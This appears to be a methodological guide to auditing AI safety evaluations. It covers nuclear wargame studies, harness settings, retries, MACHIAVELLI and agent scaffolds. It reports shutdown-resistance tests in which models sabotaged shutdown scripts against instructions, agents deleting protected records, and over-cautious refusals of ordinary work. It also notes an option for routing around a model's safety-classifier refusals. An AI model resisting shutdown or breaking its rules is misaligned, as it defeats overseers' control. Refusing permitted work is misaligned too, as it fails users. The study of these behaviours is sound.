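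The disputed figures and comparisons mix actions the models chose with actions imposed on them. A table of nuclear thresholds shows strategic war in 14% of GPT-5.2's games and 0% of Claude's. Just below it, Payne argues that Claude's ceiling seems learned because "both Gemini and GPT proved willing to reach 1000". GPT-5.2 did not show that willingness, as Payne acknowledges two paragraphs later. Payne also writes in several footnotes that GPT-5.2 chose strategic nuclear war, and notes in one that it called this choice "controlled" and "limited". Those words better describe what GPT-5.2 actually chose, which was a set of tactical strikes on military targets.

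Claude's clean record was partly luck. Claude reached exactly 850 ten times, and an accidental jump of two or three rungs from there leads to all-out war. If the three sizes of jump are equally likely (the paper gives no odds), the chance of at least one such war in ten choices of 850 is 29% at the lowest accident rate and 65% at the highest.

An example of deception has a similar flaw. Payne lists GPT-5.2's last move in one game as a signal of 725 followed by an action of 1,000, and presents it as a model exploiting its reputation for not following through. But GPT-5.2 had chosen 725, so its signal was honest, even though its opponent didn't expect so large a strike. If the paper's tables of signals and actions use executed actions throughout, accidents could account for a fair share of the apparent deception. Accidents make up 7% of all actions in the tournament, while the share of actions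 that exceeded their signals ranges from 10% for GPT-5.2 to 24% for Gemini.

The King's College London press release *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) leaves out the accident rule, which the paper discloses as a design choice. It reports that GPT-5.2 sometimes climbed to the highest nuclear thresholds under a deadline, without explaining how it got there. The headline is about signalling, which the models did choose, but a quotation further down gives 95% for tactical use, and a hurried reader could easily confuse the two.

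Payne also responds to the broader objection that the Cold War features of the two states may have steered the models. Three models given the same briefings behaved very differently, and each kept its style whichever side it played. This is good support for the comparisons between models, and the same argument applies to most of the game's rules. It is less useful for defending the overall level of nuclear use, because a rule that rewards escalation could increase nuclear use by all three models.

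### Effects that a recount misses

A recount removes only the direct effect of a rule. An accident that the engine causes on turn 6 also changes what the opponent reads on turn 7, and every later choice responds to a history that includes the engine's actions.

The memory rule probably strengthens this effect. The paper's sample panel lists the opponent's action after the word "Chose" and labels a large gap as a major escalation beyond the signal. A separate record keeps the worst breaches in view for ten turns or more. Payne observes that models treated opponents' accidents as deliberate, and compares this to the fundamental attribution error, the human habit of explaining other people's behaviour by character instead of circumstances. But if the panel shows accidents like any other action, the model had just read that its opponent chose the move, so believing the move was deliberate is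 hardly a bias.

It is also unclear whether accidents affected who won. In the paper's description of a turn, the engine calculates territory before it applies accidents. If the code follows that order, GPT-5.2's two accidental wars could not have changed the outcome, since each came on the last turn of its game. If the code applies accidents first, they may have decided both games, which GPT-5.2 appears to have won. Without them, it might have won as few as four of its eight deadline games instead of six. Neither accident could serve the rule's stated purpose, because GPT-5.2 had no turn left in which to explain itself.

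### Escalation as the way to win

An environment can also produce escalation without replacing any of the model's actions, if escalating is how a player wins. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a wargame that suggests this. League and Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the United States, had AI players lead Red and Blue, two nuclear-armed nations with an old border dispute. At first, the players set their own agendas, and they staged nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without the demonstrations. Finally, the analysts gave Red the explicit objective of resolving the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

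League and Dawson suggest that escalation may come from a game's objectives rather than the model's disposition. If so, they write, earlier studies are "measures of the harness, not the models". A rival explanation, from the nuclear policy scholars Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, is that models learn to escalate from training text full of deterrence theory and coercive strategy.

Payne's scenarios do supply objectives, and some are extreme. In the competition over mineral deposits, whoever holds more territory on turn 15 takes everything. In the first-strike scenario, both sides are told that success "requires decisive nuclear action". But the Livermore game also differed from Payne's in that its players wrote their moves freely instead of picking from a menu. League and Dawson acknowledge that three setups with a few runs each cannot separate the explanations, and that they do not know which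 difference mattered. Their essay also leaves unclear whether Red kept its new weapons in the final setup. If it did, the result may have required both the weapons and the objective. The runs justify a proper experiment, but they are weak grounds for preferring either theory.

### Ablations that would separate the game from the model

The easiest test is to replace the language models with two players that choose at random and run the same engine. A critical blog post, *Did Kenneth Payne's nuclear AI study fuel a credibility crisis for Anthropic?*, objects to the lack of a baseline, among other things, and arithmetic supports this objection. Six of the 30 options have values of 450 or above, so a random player picks one of them 20% of the time. In a seven-turn game between two random players, there is a 96% chance that at least one of these options is picked (1 − 0.8¹⁴), and Payne's games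 averaged almost 16 turns. The 95% figure by itself is therefore weak evidence about the models. The unused concessions are more informative, because a random player would choose one of them 27% of the time.

To measure the accidents' full effect, the auditor can restart each affected game from just before its first accident and keep the action the model chose. Comparing several continuations with and without the accident accounts for later reactions, which a recount omits. It would be more thorough to run the whole tournament with the rule switched off, or with accidents equally likely to raise or lower an action.

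An auditor can test the payoffs by changing how players gain territory. If nuclear use stays common when a higher action no longer wins ground, the territory rule wasn't causing it. The auditor could also remove the nuclear gate, the rule that gives a side a reason to use a tactical weapon before making strategic threats, and check whether the models knew about it. A payoff the player doesn't know about can influence its choices only through the results it sees.

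*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) takes the opposite approach and keeps the payoffs fixed. Every model receives the same nine rounds of escalating history and makes one decision in the tenth and last round. Launching is always the winning move, so the launch rate is hard to interpret, because a model may just be playing the game well. But a difference in that rate between two prompt languages can't come from the rules, which are identical, or from an opponent's reactions, since there are none.

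Payne concedes that the deadlines belong to particular scenarios, so the effect of time pressure is mixed with the effect of the story. GPT-5.2 held back in some early rounds of the first-strike scenario that had no enforced deadline, which suggests that the deadline matters, though the paper gives no counts for these rounds. To isolate the deadline's effect, a test would run every scenario both with and without one. According to the blog post, the repository has separate scripts for open-ended and deadline games. An auditor should compare them line by line, because any other difference between the scripts would look like an effect of the deadline.

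To separate the effects of objectives and menus, League and Dawson propose keeping the model version and scenario fixed while testing all four combinations of two conditions: whether players receive goals or set their own, and whether they choose moves from a menu or write them freely. If nuclear use changes with the goals in both formats, the game's objectives are the better explanation. If it stays high even when players set their own goals and write their own moves, the model's disposition becomes a more likely explanation, though the scenario text could still be pushing the model towards war.

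Prompts and settings can have large effects even when the rules stay the same. Elbaum and Panter re-ran the Rivera wargame, changing only the temperature or a few dozen words of the prompt. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.01 cut the average escalation score by 48%, and asking the model to think about de-escalation cut it by 57%. The second result is not very surprising, since the prompt mentioned de-escalation, and they used only one small model and ten runs per condition. If the model that wrote the daily summaries also ran at the lower temperature, that change affected the environment as well as the players.

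All of these comparisons need repeated runs. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models nuclear policy questions outside any game, so the recorded answer is always the model's own choice. They asked each question five times and shuffled the options each time. They also varied which country the model was advising and added sentences that raised the stakes. In the crisis scenarios, models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model. The added sentences raised that rate for three of the eight models.

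All five answers agreed on only 43% of the crisis prompts. With that much variation between identical runs, one game for each pairing and scenario isn't enough to tell whether a change of rules made a difference, and Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for robust statistics. League and Dawson estimate that their experiment would take a few hundred runs. Three hundred would give each of the four combinations 75 runs, and a gap of up to about 16 percentage points between two of them could still be due to chance.

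## Checking default parameters, limits and hard-coded lists

In the code, a setting that nobody thought about looks the same as one chosen carefully, and it can change a result just as much.

In October and November 2024, the AI safety institutes of the United States, Britain and Singapore tested the open model Llama 3.1 405B on the same school mathematics problems, from the GSM8K test. All three showed it eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. The model scored 96.4% in the American test, 94.8% in the British and 89.9% in the Singaporean. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports that the teams shared code and logs, read the transcripts together and traced the differences to how each harness extracted the model's answer and how many tokens it allowed for reasoning. After correction, Singapore's score rose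 to 96.2%. Its error rate fell from 10.1% to 3.8%, so the harness had caused more than 60% of the errors Singapore first attributed to the model.

The institutes also got different results on a reading test, but they could explain the gap without debugging code because they had varied the prompts on purpose. The American team spent extra time on its instructions and scored 82.7, against 73.3 for the British team.

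*I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, by a researcher with a medical background, compares the mathematics result to three laboratories getting different readings from one blood sample, and criticises the network for noting the problem and moving on. That is a little harsh, since the network's second exercise built on the finding, and Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* recommends that institutes agree on consistent evaluation infrastructure. But GSM8K needs only one reply per problem, while an agent's run may contain hundreds, and a token limit or a parser can spoil any of them.

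### Tracing a value to its source

The auditor starts at the line of code where a setting takes effect and works outwards through the function's default, the configuration files, the launch script and the command line. The auditor then checks the log to confirm which value the run used.

Suppose the auditor of the hospital test wants to know why runs stopped at 30 messages. The agent's loop has a default limit of 50, the task file sets 100, and the launch script sets 30. The script's history shows that a developer added the 30-message limit to save money while checking that the code worked, and never removed it. The runs therefore used a limit that nobody had chosen for the study.

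Real harnesses also have several layers of settings. Inspect Evals' *GDM Dangerous Capabilities* describes a set of tests that check whether a model can reason about its own situation. One test has a default limit of 80 messages, a separate file can supply the model's name, and the sample commands change the temperature to 0.5 or run at most 10 test items.

When a setting is defined in more than one place, the outermost value usually applies. In Inspect, for example, the command line overrides the task file's setting for how many errors to tolerate. But code that runs later can reverse this order. UK AISI's *Errors and Limits*, an older page of Inspect's documentation, includes an agent loop that writes a default limit of 50 messages into the run's state when it starts. This would replace any limit set in the task file, so someone who read only the task file would report the wrong number.

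If no layer supplies a value, the company hosting the model does. UK AISI's *inspect_ai*, the reference page for Inspect's functions, notes that default reasoning effort varies by provider and model. Inspect normally logs the first few raw requests to each model, plus any that fail. If those requests have no temperature field, the provider's default applied, and the auditor has to find out what it was on the date of the run. The auditor should also check that the model that answered is the one requested. For Claude models only, Inspect has an option to pass a request to another model when the first one's safety classifiers refuse it. With that option on, some actions in a run may come from a model not named in the headline.

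The same settings can also stop a run at different points in different versions of the framework. UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026) records a fix in Inspect's release of 31 October. When certain agents that run inside the sandbox reach their own limits, Inspect now ends only those agents rather than the whole attempt.

The auditor should ask the authors about any value that nobody seems to have chosen, such as a framework default, a number added in an unrelated code change, or a number copied from a manual. The hospital's limit of 30 messages also appears in a code example in Inspect's manual, which warns that its time limits are "examples only".

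### Which way each setting can push a score

Nearly every setting can move a safety score in either direction.

| Setting | How it can make a model look safer | How it can make a model look more dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Near 0, a harmful choice that the model rarely makes may never appear | At high values, unlikely choices become more common |
| Reasoning effort | At low effort, the model fails at a difficult attack | At low effort, it overlooks a rule it would otherwise obey |
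| Token, step and time limits | The run ends before the harm | The run ends before the agent reports or undoes the harm |
| Limit on tool output | The model never reads the password it might have stolen | The model never reads the rule against what it is doing |
| Retries | Harmful runs crash more often, and harmless re-runs replace them | Harmless runs crash more often, and harmful re-runs replace them |
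| Number of runs | A few runs miss a rare harm | The chance of at least one harmful run grows with each extra run |
| Task subset | The tasks that tempt the model are missing | Only the tempting tasks remain |
| Memory and processors | An attack tool crashes | A harmless method crashes, leaving only the harmful one |

An evaluation needs more than one run per task, even with the temperature set to 0. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs of programming agents, using three models and two scaffolds. Scores based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they used, and the standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature 0.

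Auditors cannot always recover the reasoning effort used in a run. *Terminal-Bench*, a page by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes that some agent tools fix the effort or adjust it during a run, and that an evaluator can't see or correct this. In those cases, a claim about the results should name the tool and its version.

A token limit can cap a single reply or the whole run. In Inspect, the default cap on a reply depends on the model. The cap on a run counts all tokens by default, including the conversation so far, which the scaffold resends at every call, so each call uses more tokens than the last. Suppose each call adds 2,000 tokens to the conversation, 500 written by the model and 1,500 returned by tools. The *k*th call then processes about 2,000*k* tokens, and *n* calls process about 1,000 × *n*(*n* + 1) in total. A limit of 500,000 tokens ends the run at the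 22nd call. If the limit counted only what the model writes, which Inspect also allows, the agent would get 1,000 calls. A paper that reports "a limit of 500,000 tokens" could be using either method of counting.

Inspect's time limits can count either clock time or only working time, which excludes most waiting, such as waiting for an overloaded model service. Under a clock limit, an agent gets fewer steps when the service is busy, which can lower the measured harm rate.

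By default, Inspect also truncates any tool output longer than 16 kilobytes. If the hospital's records policy were longer than that and the ban on deleting audit files fell in the missing part, a model that deleted those files would be breaking a rule that was never in its input. The auditor should search the logs for truncated outputs and check what text was removed.

Missing tasks are easier to deal with because the auditor can calculate the largest effect they could have had on the score. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 problems in a programming test because of infrastructure trouble. The missing 23 are 4.6% of the test, so a model's score on the full test could vary by up to 4.6 percentage points, depending on how many of them it would have solved.

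### Failed attempts and retries

By default, Inspect stops the whole evaluation at the first error. This is inconvenient in a long test, so evaluators often allow some errors. The failed attempts then get no score, as UK AISI's *Handling Errors* explains.

Leaving out failed runs is harmless only if the failures are unrelated to the behaviour under test. Suppose an agent deletes protected records in 30 of 100 runs, and half of those deletions crash the server before the scorer can check it, while no other run crashes. The scored runs then contain 15 deletions in 85, or 18%, instead of the true 30%. Repeating each crashed run until it finishes doesn't help, because each new attempt has the same odds. The expected rate stays at 18%, but having 100 completed runs makes it look more reliable.

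Inspect does not make such retries by default, and it keeps the original errors in the log. UK AISI warns that retries can bias results and advises evaluators to compare the retried attempts with the rest. Another option scores a failed attempt on the state it had reached. In the example, this would restore the 30% if the scorer can still read the crashed server's files.

A similar setting controls how refusals are scored. When a provider's content filter blocks a reply, Inspect by default continues and scores whatever the agent produced. The opposite setting treats the refusal as an error. If the evaluators tolerate errors, the attempt is then left out of the score. Leaving out attempts can raise the harm rate, as dropping 20 runs did in the hospital test.

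### Memory and processor allowance

The computer that runs the environment can also affect how well an agent performs. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes how the company noticed this on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks for agents. Anthropic's scores didn't match the official leaderboard, and up to 6% of tasks failed, mostly for reasons unrelated to the model's ability.

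A container has two memory settings, the amount the system reserves for it and the amount at which the system kills it. Anthropic had set both to the figure recommended for each task, so a brief spike in memory use could end an attempt. The official leaderboard's hosting service tolerated such spikes. Anthropic then ran the same model, scaffold and tasks under six allowances, from strict enforcement to no cap.

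Raising the allowance to three times the recommended figure reduced infrastructure errors from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the change in success rate was small enough to be due to chance. Most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. Raising the allowance further reduced errors by only another 1.6 points, but success rose by almost 4 points because agents could now install large packages and run heavy test suites. Without a cap, success was 6 points higher than under strict enforcement.

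Some models needed the extra memory more than others. On one statistics task, some models first installed many standard software packages and ran out of memory before writing any of the solution, while others wrote the mathematics from scratch and needed very little. A tight memory limit therefore favours some models, and a comparison of two models on a hacking test could partly measure which one uses tools that need less memory.

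The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Scores rose by 1.54 points with five times the baseline memory, across 227 problems with ten attempts each. Anthropic recommends publishing both memory settings and being sceptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the configurations are documented and matched. The 3-point threshold comes from coding tests, so auditors shouldn't apply it to harm rates, which this work didn't measure. Anthropic has also noticed success rates changing with the time of day, probably because the model service is slower when busy, but hasn't measured this formally.

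In May 2026, the Terminal-Bench team released version 2.1, which corrects 28 of the 89 tasks. Eight of those 28 had allowed too few resources for at least one valid solution. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) found that the corrections raised scores by up to 12 points across 19 agents but hardly changed the agents' order (the rank correlation was 0.958, where 1 means an identical order). The corrections also covered unclear instructions and outdated software, so resources explain only part of the rise. Faults that hardly change a ranking can still invalidate a claim about absolute ability, such as a claim that a model falls below a danger threshold.

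For Terminal-Bench 4.0, the maintainers ran the tasks with plenty of spare capacity and then chose resource limits that did not affect the scores. They also gave every task eight hours. According to the release notes, any change to resources now counts as a new major version, and evaluators have to rerun the tests. Even so, Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes reached the default cap on output tokens, and the maintainers had not switched on a setting that allows longer replies. Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens on the whole test, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5, so the same cap was a much tighter limit for Sonnet 5.

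### The hard-coded list in MACHIAVELLI

Researchers in deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks by trial and error, met these problems years earlier. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2018), Henderson and colleagues ran an algorithm ten times, changing only the random seed. When they averaged the runs in two groups of five, the two learning curves differed significantly. In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues compared two popular algorithms, PPO and TRPO, and found that most of PPO's advantage came from details of its code, such as how it rescaled rewards, rather than from the idea that was supposed to distinguish it.

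MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark from 2023, involves both kinds of agent. It has 134 text adventure games in which an agent earns points for achievements, and labels on each scene record harms such as killing, stealing and spying. The original paper reported a tension between reward and ethics, with agents trained by reinforcement learning to maximise points behaving less morally than an agent that chose at random. A reader who later tried to reproduce the results examined the code and raised two main objections.

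The paper gives 50,000 training steps per game, which is also the default in the function that reads the command line. Most games last about 100 steps, which suggests that each agent played its game about 500 times. But the training loop appears to count one step each time it advances all the parallel copies of a game, and a separate launch script starts 16 copies. If so, each agent played about 8,000 times (50,000 × 16 ÷ 100). The reader thought this was probably how the code works, and a log of the total moves played would confirm or refute this.

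The extra practice doesn't undermine the claim that agents trained for reward behave badly. It matters more for the paper's comparison with language models, which had no training on the games and saw only the current scene. The paper discloses both facts and explains that the models of the time could not process a whole game's history. A reader who treats the results as a contest between two kinds of agent could still easily miss how unequal their preparation was.

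The more serious objection concerned the choice of games. The main results cover 30 of the 134 games, a "test set" that the code stores as a fixed list. The paper's only explanation is that reward-trained agents do poorly on the measures of behaviour in these games, "where points and harms are positively correlated". The paper doesn't give the exact rule for choosing them. "Test set" is also a misleading name, since it normally means data kept back from training.

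Choosing games this way makes sense for testing whether an agent resists temptation, because a game in which harm never earns points can't test that. But the results can't show how often reward and ethics conflict. Even if points and harm were unrelated on average across all 134 games, the 30 with the strongest correlation would still show a tension. The paper states its selection criterion, but a headline about reward and ethics in general needs to mention it too. A more accurate claim would be that reward-trained agents did more harm than random ones in 30 games selected because harm and points were correlated. Results for the other 104 games would show how much the selection mattered.

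*Porting MACHIAVELLI to Inspect* (2026) describes a new version that keeps the original list of 30 games, and Inspect Evals' *MACHIAVELLI* now describes the benchmark itself as "thirty games". The new version's developer tested recent Claude models with one run per game, but tested Claude Opus on only 24 games because the money ran out. The write-up discloses this and calls the Opus scores only approximately comparable.

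The developer also found a rule in the original code that does not seem to appear in the paper. When a model did not answer with the number of a choice, the program picked one at random. The new version scales its scores so that a random agent gets 100. If a rule like this replaced a quarter of the choices of a model that would otherwise score 60, its score would rise to about 70 (0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 100), ignoring any effect on later scenes. The rule would also make a model that did more harm than a random agent look better than it should. Modern models can trigger such a rule. Claude Haiku, for example, nearly always began by saying it needed to think, despite being told to give only a number. The developer ran the Claude models through Inspect's own multiple-choice code, so an auditor of those scores would need to check how that code handles unreadable answers.

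## Checking the prompts, tools and scaffold the model was given

The prompt printed in a paper is often only part of what the model received. The scaffold fills in templates, adds tool descriptions, inserts messages, shortens old ones and sometimes passes parts of the task to other copies of the model. If a rule never reached the model, a violation is not evidence that the model is willing to break rules. The auditor therefore needs the exact text and tool list sent in every call to the model.

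### Reconstructing each call

The best record of what the model was given is the raw request, the data the scaffold sends to the company hosting the model. It contains the system prompt, the conversation so far, the available tools and the settings. When a log holds only a few raw requests, an auditor with the code can rebuild the rest. The auditor replaces the model with a small program that returns the replies recorded in the trajectory, feeds in the recorded tool results, and saves each request the scaffold builds. If a rebuilt request differs from a logged one, the auditor has the wrong code or settings.

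When a product's code is private, auditors can study its traffic instead. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, wanted a test scaffold that resembled Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They routed Claude Code's traffic through a proxy, a program that recorded everything passing through it. The recorded requests showed which tools Claude Code offered, how it sequenced its calls and how it managed long conversations.

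The auditor then compares each request with the previous one and looks for text that has been added or removed. Gertler and colleagues list several sources of such changes in Claude Code, including user or project instruction files, notes saved from earlier sessions, and automatic condensing of a conversation that nears the context limit. An old instruction file on an evaluator's computer could influence a test without appearing in any description of it. Condensing is a risk in long runs. If the hospital scaffold condensed old messages, the summary might keep the target of 40 gigabytes but omit the rule about the records officer.

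Gertler and colleagues also want evaluators to keep the list of tools offered to the agent in each run, because a scaffold may support many tools that a particular agent never had.

Some test conversations branch, which makes them harder to follow. In Petri, an open-source tool for testing models, a second model writes the system prompt, plays the user and invents the results of tool calls. It can also rewind the conversation when the tested model refuses or remarks that it may be in a test, and try another approach. If the tested model refuses three times and sabotages the task on the fourth attempt, someone who sees only the last branch would think it sabotaged the task straight away. Souly and colleagues report separate figures for the last branch, for any branch and for the average over branches, and an auditor should find out which of these a headline result uses.

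Once the text is complete, the auditor reads it for conflicting instructions, goals that seem to override the rules, missing options, hints that the scenario is a test, and differences from the scaffold real users have.

### Conflicting instructions

A 2025 dispute showed how much conflicting instructions can matter. Palisade Research, a group that looks for dangerous behaviour in AI models, gave models a series of simple maths problems and a command line. Partway through, the model saw a notice that its machine would shut down if it requested the next problem. The model could edit the shutdown script, but the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the script in 7 of 100 runs.

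The prompt also told the model to keep requesting problems until it received a message that it was done. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind read the reasoning of another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, in the same test and concluded that it was trying to finish the job rather than to survive. When they reworded the prompt to say that allowing the shutdown took priority over the problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini all stopped resisting.

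Palisade followed up with more than 100,000 runs on 13 models, varying the wording and position of the instruction. Resistance depended heavily on how clear the instruction was, as Rajamanoharan and Nanda would expect. But some models still interfered in up to 97% of runs when the prompt explicitly told them not to. Models were also less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, which is supposed to carry more authority than a user's message.

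The rewording experiment is a strong objection to reading the original 7% as evidence of a drive for self-preservation. The follow-up addresses a different objection, that models interfere only when their instructions are ambiguous. It doesn't establish a motive, because a model that disobeys a clear instruction may still be trying to finish its maths problems. Together, the experiments support the claim that some models disable a shutdown script against instructions, but not that they do it to survive.

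The hospital prompt has the same weakness, because it doesn't specify whether freeing the space or protecting the records comes first. The message telling the model to proceed also leaves it no way to stop. An auditor could add a tool for ending the run and a sentence such as "If you cannot free the space within the rules, report that and stop", then repeat the runs. A high deletion rate under the original prompt would still be worth knowing, because real managers write ambiguous instructions too, but anyone reporting it would have to mention the ambiguity.

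Auditors need to read the instructions given to other models in the test just as carefully. Souly and colleagues told the model that ran their scenarios to try to find misalignment, and it sometimes made the task objectionable in scenarios meant as harmless controls. For example, it turned a task about improving a model's maths into one about teaching that model to solve pupils' homework instead of giving teaching advice, and some of the tested models refused. Souly and colleagues noticed this and added a version without that instruction. An auditor who had read only the tested model's prompt would have blamed the model for refusing ordinary research.

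A benchmark's instructions can also conflict with the scaffold's. When *Safety Under Scaffolding* tested another scaffold for possible inclusion, the benchmark's restrictive system prompt stopped GPT-5.2 from using the scaffold's functions in all ten cases.

### A scaffold that dropped the answer options

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, David Gringras tested whether safety scores hold up when a model runs inside a scaffold. Gringras registered the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data, then put 2,617 questions to six models, each in four configurations. The questions came from four benchmarks: BBQ for social bias, TruthfulQA for common misconceptions, a set for sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user seems to believe), and a combination of XSTest and OR-Bench for when to refuse. This produced 62,808 answers, of which 60,112 remained after exclusions.

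| Configuration | What happens to a question | Safe answers |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The model answers in one call | 75.9% |
| ReAct | The model can reason, use three simple tools and continue for up to five rounds | 75.1% |
| Multi-agent | A second copy of the model criticises the answer, and the first may revise it once | 75.0% |
| Map-reduce | The model splits the question into parts, answers each part separately and combines the answers | 68.6% |

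ReAct and multi-agent stayed within the 2-point margin that Gringras had set in advance for calling two configurations equivalent. Map-reduce lowered the score by 7.3 points, or one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions. Gringras built the pipeline mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, which was also one of the six models tested, but the drop was still 5.6 points with that model excluded.

To find the cause, Gringras recorded what each call contained in 150 map-reduce runs. Half of the original questions had visible answer options. The options appeared in none of the 150 inputs to the first worker (the call that answers the first part), 3 of 148 inputs to the second and 5 of 125 to the third. Those totals include questions that never had options, so the options survived somewhat more often than these 0–4% figures suggest, but still rarely. Without them, the workers were answering open questions,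 and the final call, which saw the full question again, had to use their answers to choose from options the workers had never seen.

Gringras next added the options to every worker's prompt and ran 200 questions again, half from BBQ and half from TruthfulQA.

| Model | Safe answers, direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
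| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

In *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, an earlier post about the study, Gringras concluded that "the scaffold finding was actually a format finding". The revised paper is rightly more cautious, because the repair changed more than one thing. It also told workers to consider the options, so whatever it failed to recover could have several causes.

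You can't tell from a scaffold's name whether it has this fault. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, has its own map-reduce chain, in which the workers also see the original question. DeepSeek's score on 50 BBQ questions fell 4 points with LangChain's chain and 28 points with Gringras's version.

The reassuring result for ReAct provides little evidence about agents that take hundreds of steps, because about three-quarters of the runs were a single model call with extra instructions. The ReAct scaffold calls the model again only after the model uses a tool, and just 3,517 of the 14,441 ReAct records with the relevant data contain a tool call.

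### Averages that hide opposite effects

Map-reduce raised the average sycophancy score by only 0.4 points, but the scores of individual models changed much more. Opus 4.6 resisted the user's view in 32.2% of answers, down from 49.0%, while Llama 4 resisted it in 29.8%, up from 11.0%.

Llama 4 may have done better partly because its sub-questions more often left out the text that encourages a model to agree with the user. Each sycophancy question begins with a description of the user. The recorded sub-questions mentioned the user's politics, values or opinions in half of cases for Opus and about a quarter for Llama 4. Opus resisted the user's view in 18.7% of cases with such a mention and 46.0% without one, and Llama 4 showed a similar gap (12.4% against 35.8%). This is only a correlation, and the final call included the whole description anyway.

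Gringras reports that the choice of scaffold explained 0.5% of the variation in outcomes and the choice of benchmark 15.1%. Auditors still can't ignore scaffolds, because the 0.5% is a share of the variation between single answers, each of which is either safe or unsafe. With about 74% of answers safe, that variance is 0.74 × 0.26, or roughly 0.19. The variance between the four averages in the first table is about 0.0009, which is half a percent of 0.19. A scaffold that causes an extra unsafe answer in every 14 therefore adds very little to this measure, and effects that cancel out between models add nothing.

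The wording inside a scaffold also had large effects. In a further experiment, Gringras compared three scaffolds that made the same four calls and differed only in how insistently they told the model to check for bias. The most insistent version lowered accuracy on BBQ for all six models, by 2.3 points for Opus and 22.0 for Mistral. Most of the loss came from questions whose answer was in the passage. Models increasingly replied that the answer could not be determined (31.6% of the time, up from 9.4%). This is excessive caution rather than prejudice, although the earlier post describes the drop in accuracy as bias getting worse. Similar instructions to look for misconceptions raised scores on TruthfulQA.

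Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice, and none has an agent acting in an environment. An auditor of an agent test should trace what reached each call in the same way, but can't assume the effects will be the same size.

### Scoring errors in the same study

Some of the study's most dramatic results were mistakes that Gringras caught. While testing commercial agent frameworks, Gringras found a 48-point gap on a set of factual questions used as a control. A faulty text pattern for extracting the chosen answer caused the entire gap. The scores looked plausible, and Gringras found the bug only by reading the raw answers alongside the scores.

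An early version of the paper also used keywords to detect refusals, instead of the language model judge specified in the registered plan. Long explanations of a refusal often contain words that look like partial compliance. When Gringras switched to the planned judge, four of five exploratory findings changed substantially (five, according to the earlier post). An apparent 14.2-point fall for DeepSeek became a 3.6-point rise, a 28.6-point drop in one measure of agreement disappeared, and a rate of information leaking between calls fell from 39.3% to 4.4%. Only a finding about excessive refusals changed little.

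The revised paper corrects other errors. The provider had sent 2,000 sycophancy questions meant for Gemini 3 Pro to the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 66 records for GPT-5.2 contained the prompt for a different question. The earlier post had listed Gemini as the most sycophantic of the six models, with 6.0% of its answers resisting the user, but the revised paper drops that result. The difference between multiple-choice and open-ended scores on BBQ also shrank from 16.2 points in the post to 4.8 in the paper. Anyone who cites the study should say which version they used.

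### Comparing whole scaffolds

Few evaluators test many models in many scaffolds on real agent tasks. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models in five popular scaffolds, which it calls harnesses: Claude Code, Codex, Hermes, OpenClaw and Pi. The agents worked on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting records. Each model attempted each task three times at each of three effort levels in every scaffold, except that one model did not run in Hermes. This made 53,100 runs in total. Most tasks had both correctness criteria and safety criteria, such as keeping private information out of an email.

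Agents in ShellBench failed at least one safety criterion in 15.7% of runs, and the scaffold made little difference on average. Claude Code had the most failures and Codex the fewest, a gap of 3.0 points. Among runs that left files behind, the gap was only 0.5 points, which could be chance. Unfinished work may therefore explain much of the gap, because an agent can fail some safety criteria by leaving something out. For example, one criterion requires a plan to keep a child's school pickup covered, and an answer that never mentions the pickup fails. When human annotators checked the model that judged the runs, they confirmed only 10 of the 17 safety failures it had reported. ShellBench is therefore better evidence of how carefully agents work than of whether they act dangerously.

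The choice of model accounted for 75.5% of the variation in safety failures and the choice of scaffold for 4.7%. These percentages aren't comparable with Gringras's, because Koc and colleagues analysed averages for whole configurations rather than single answers. The remaining fifth combines chance with the effects of particular scaffolds on particular models. The pairing of model and scaffold clearly affected task success. GPT-6 Astra's pass rate was 4.3 percentage points higher than Claude Fable 5.2's in Pi and 7.6 points lower in Claude Code.

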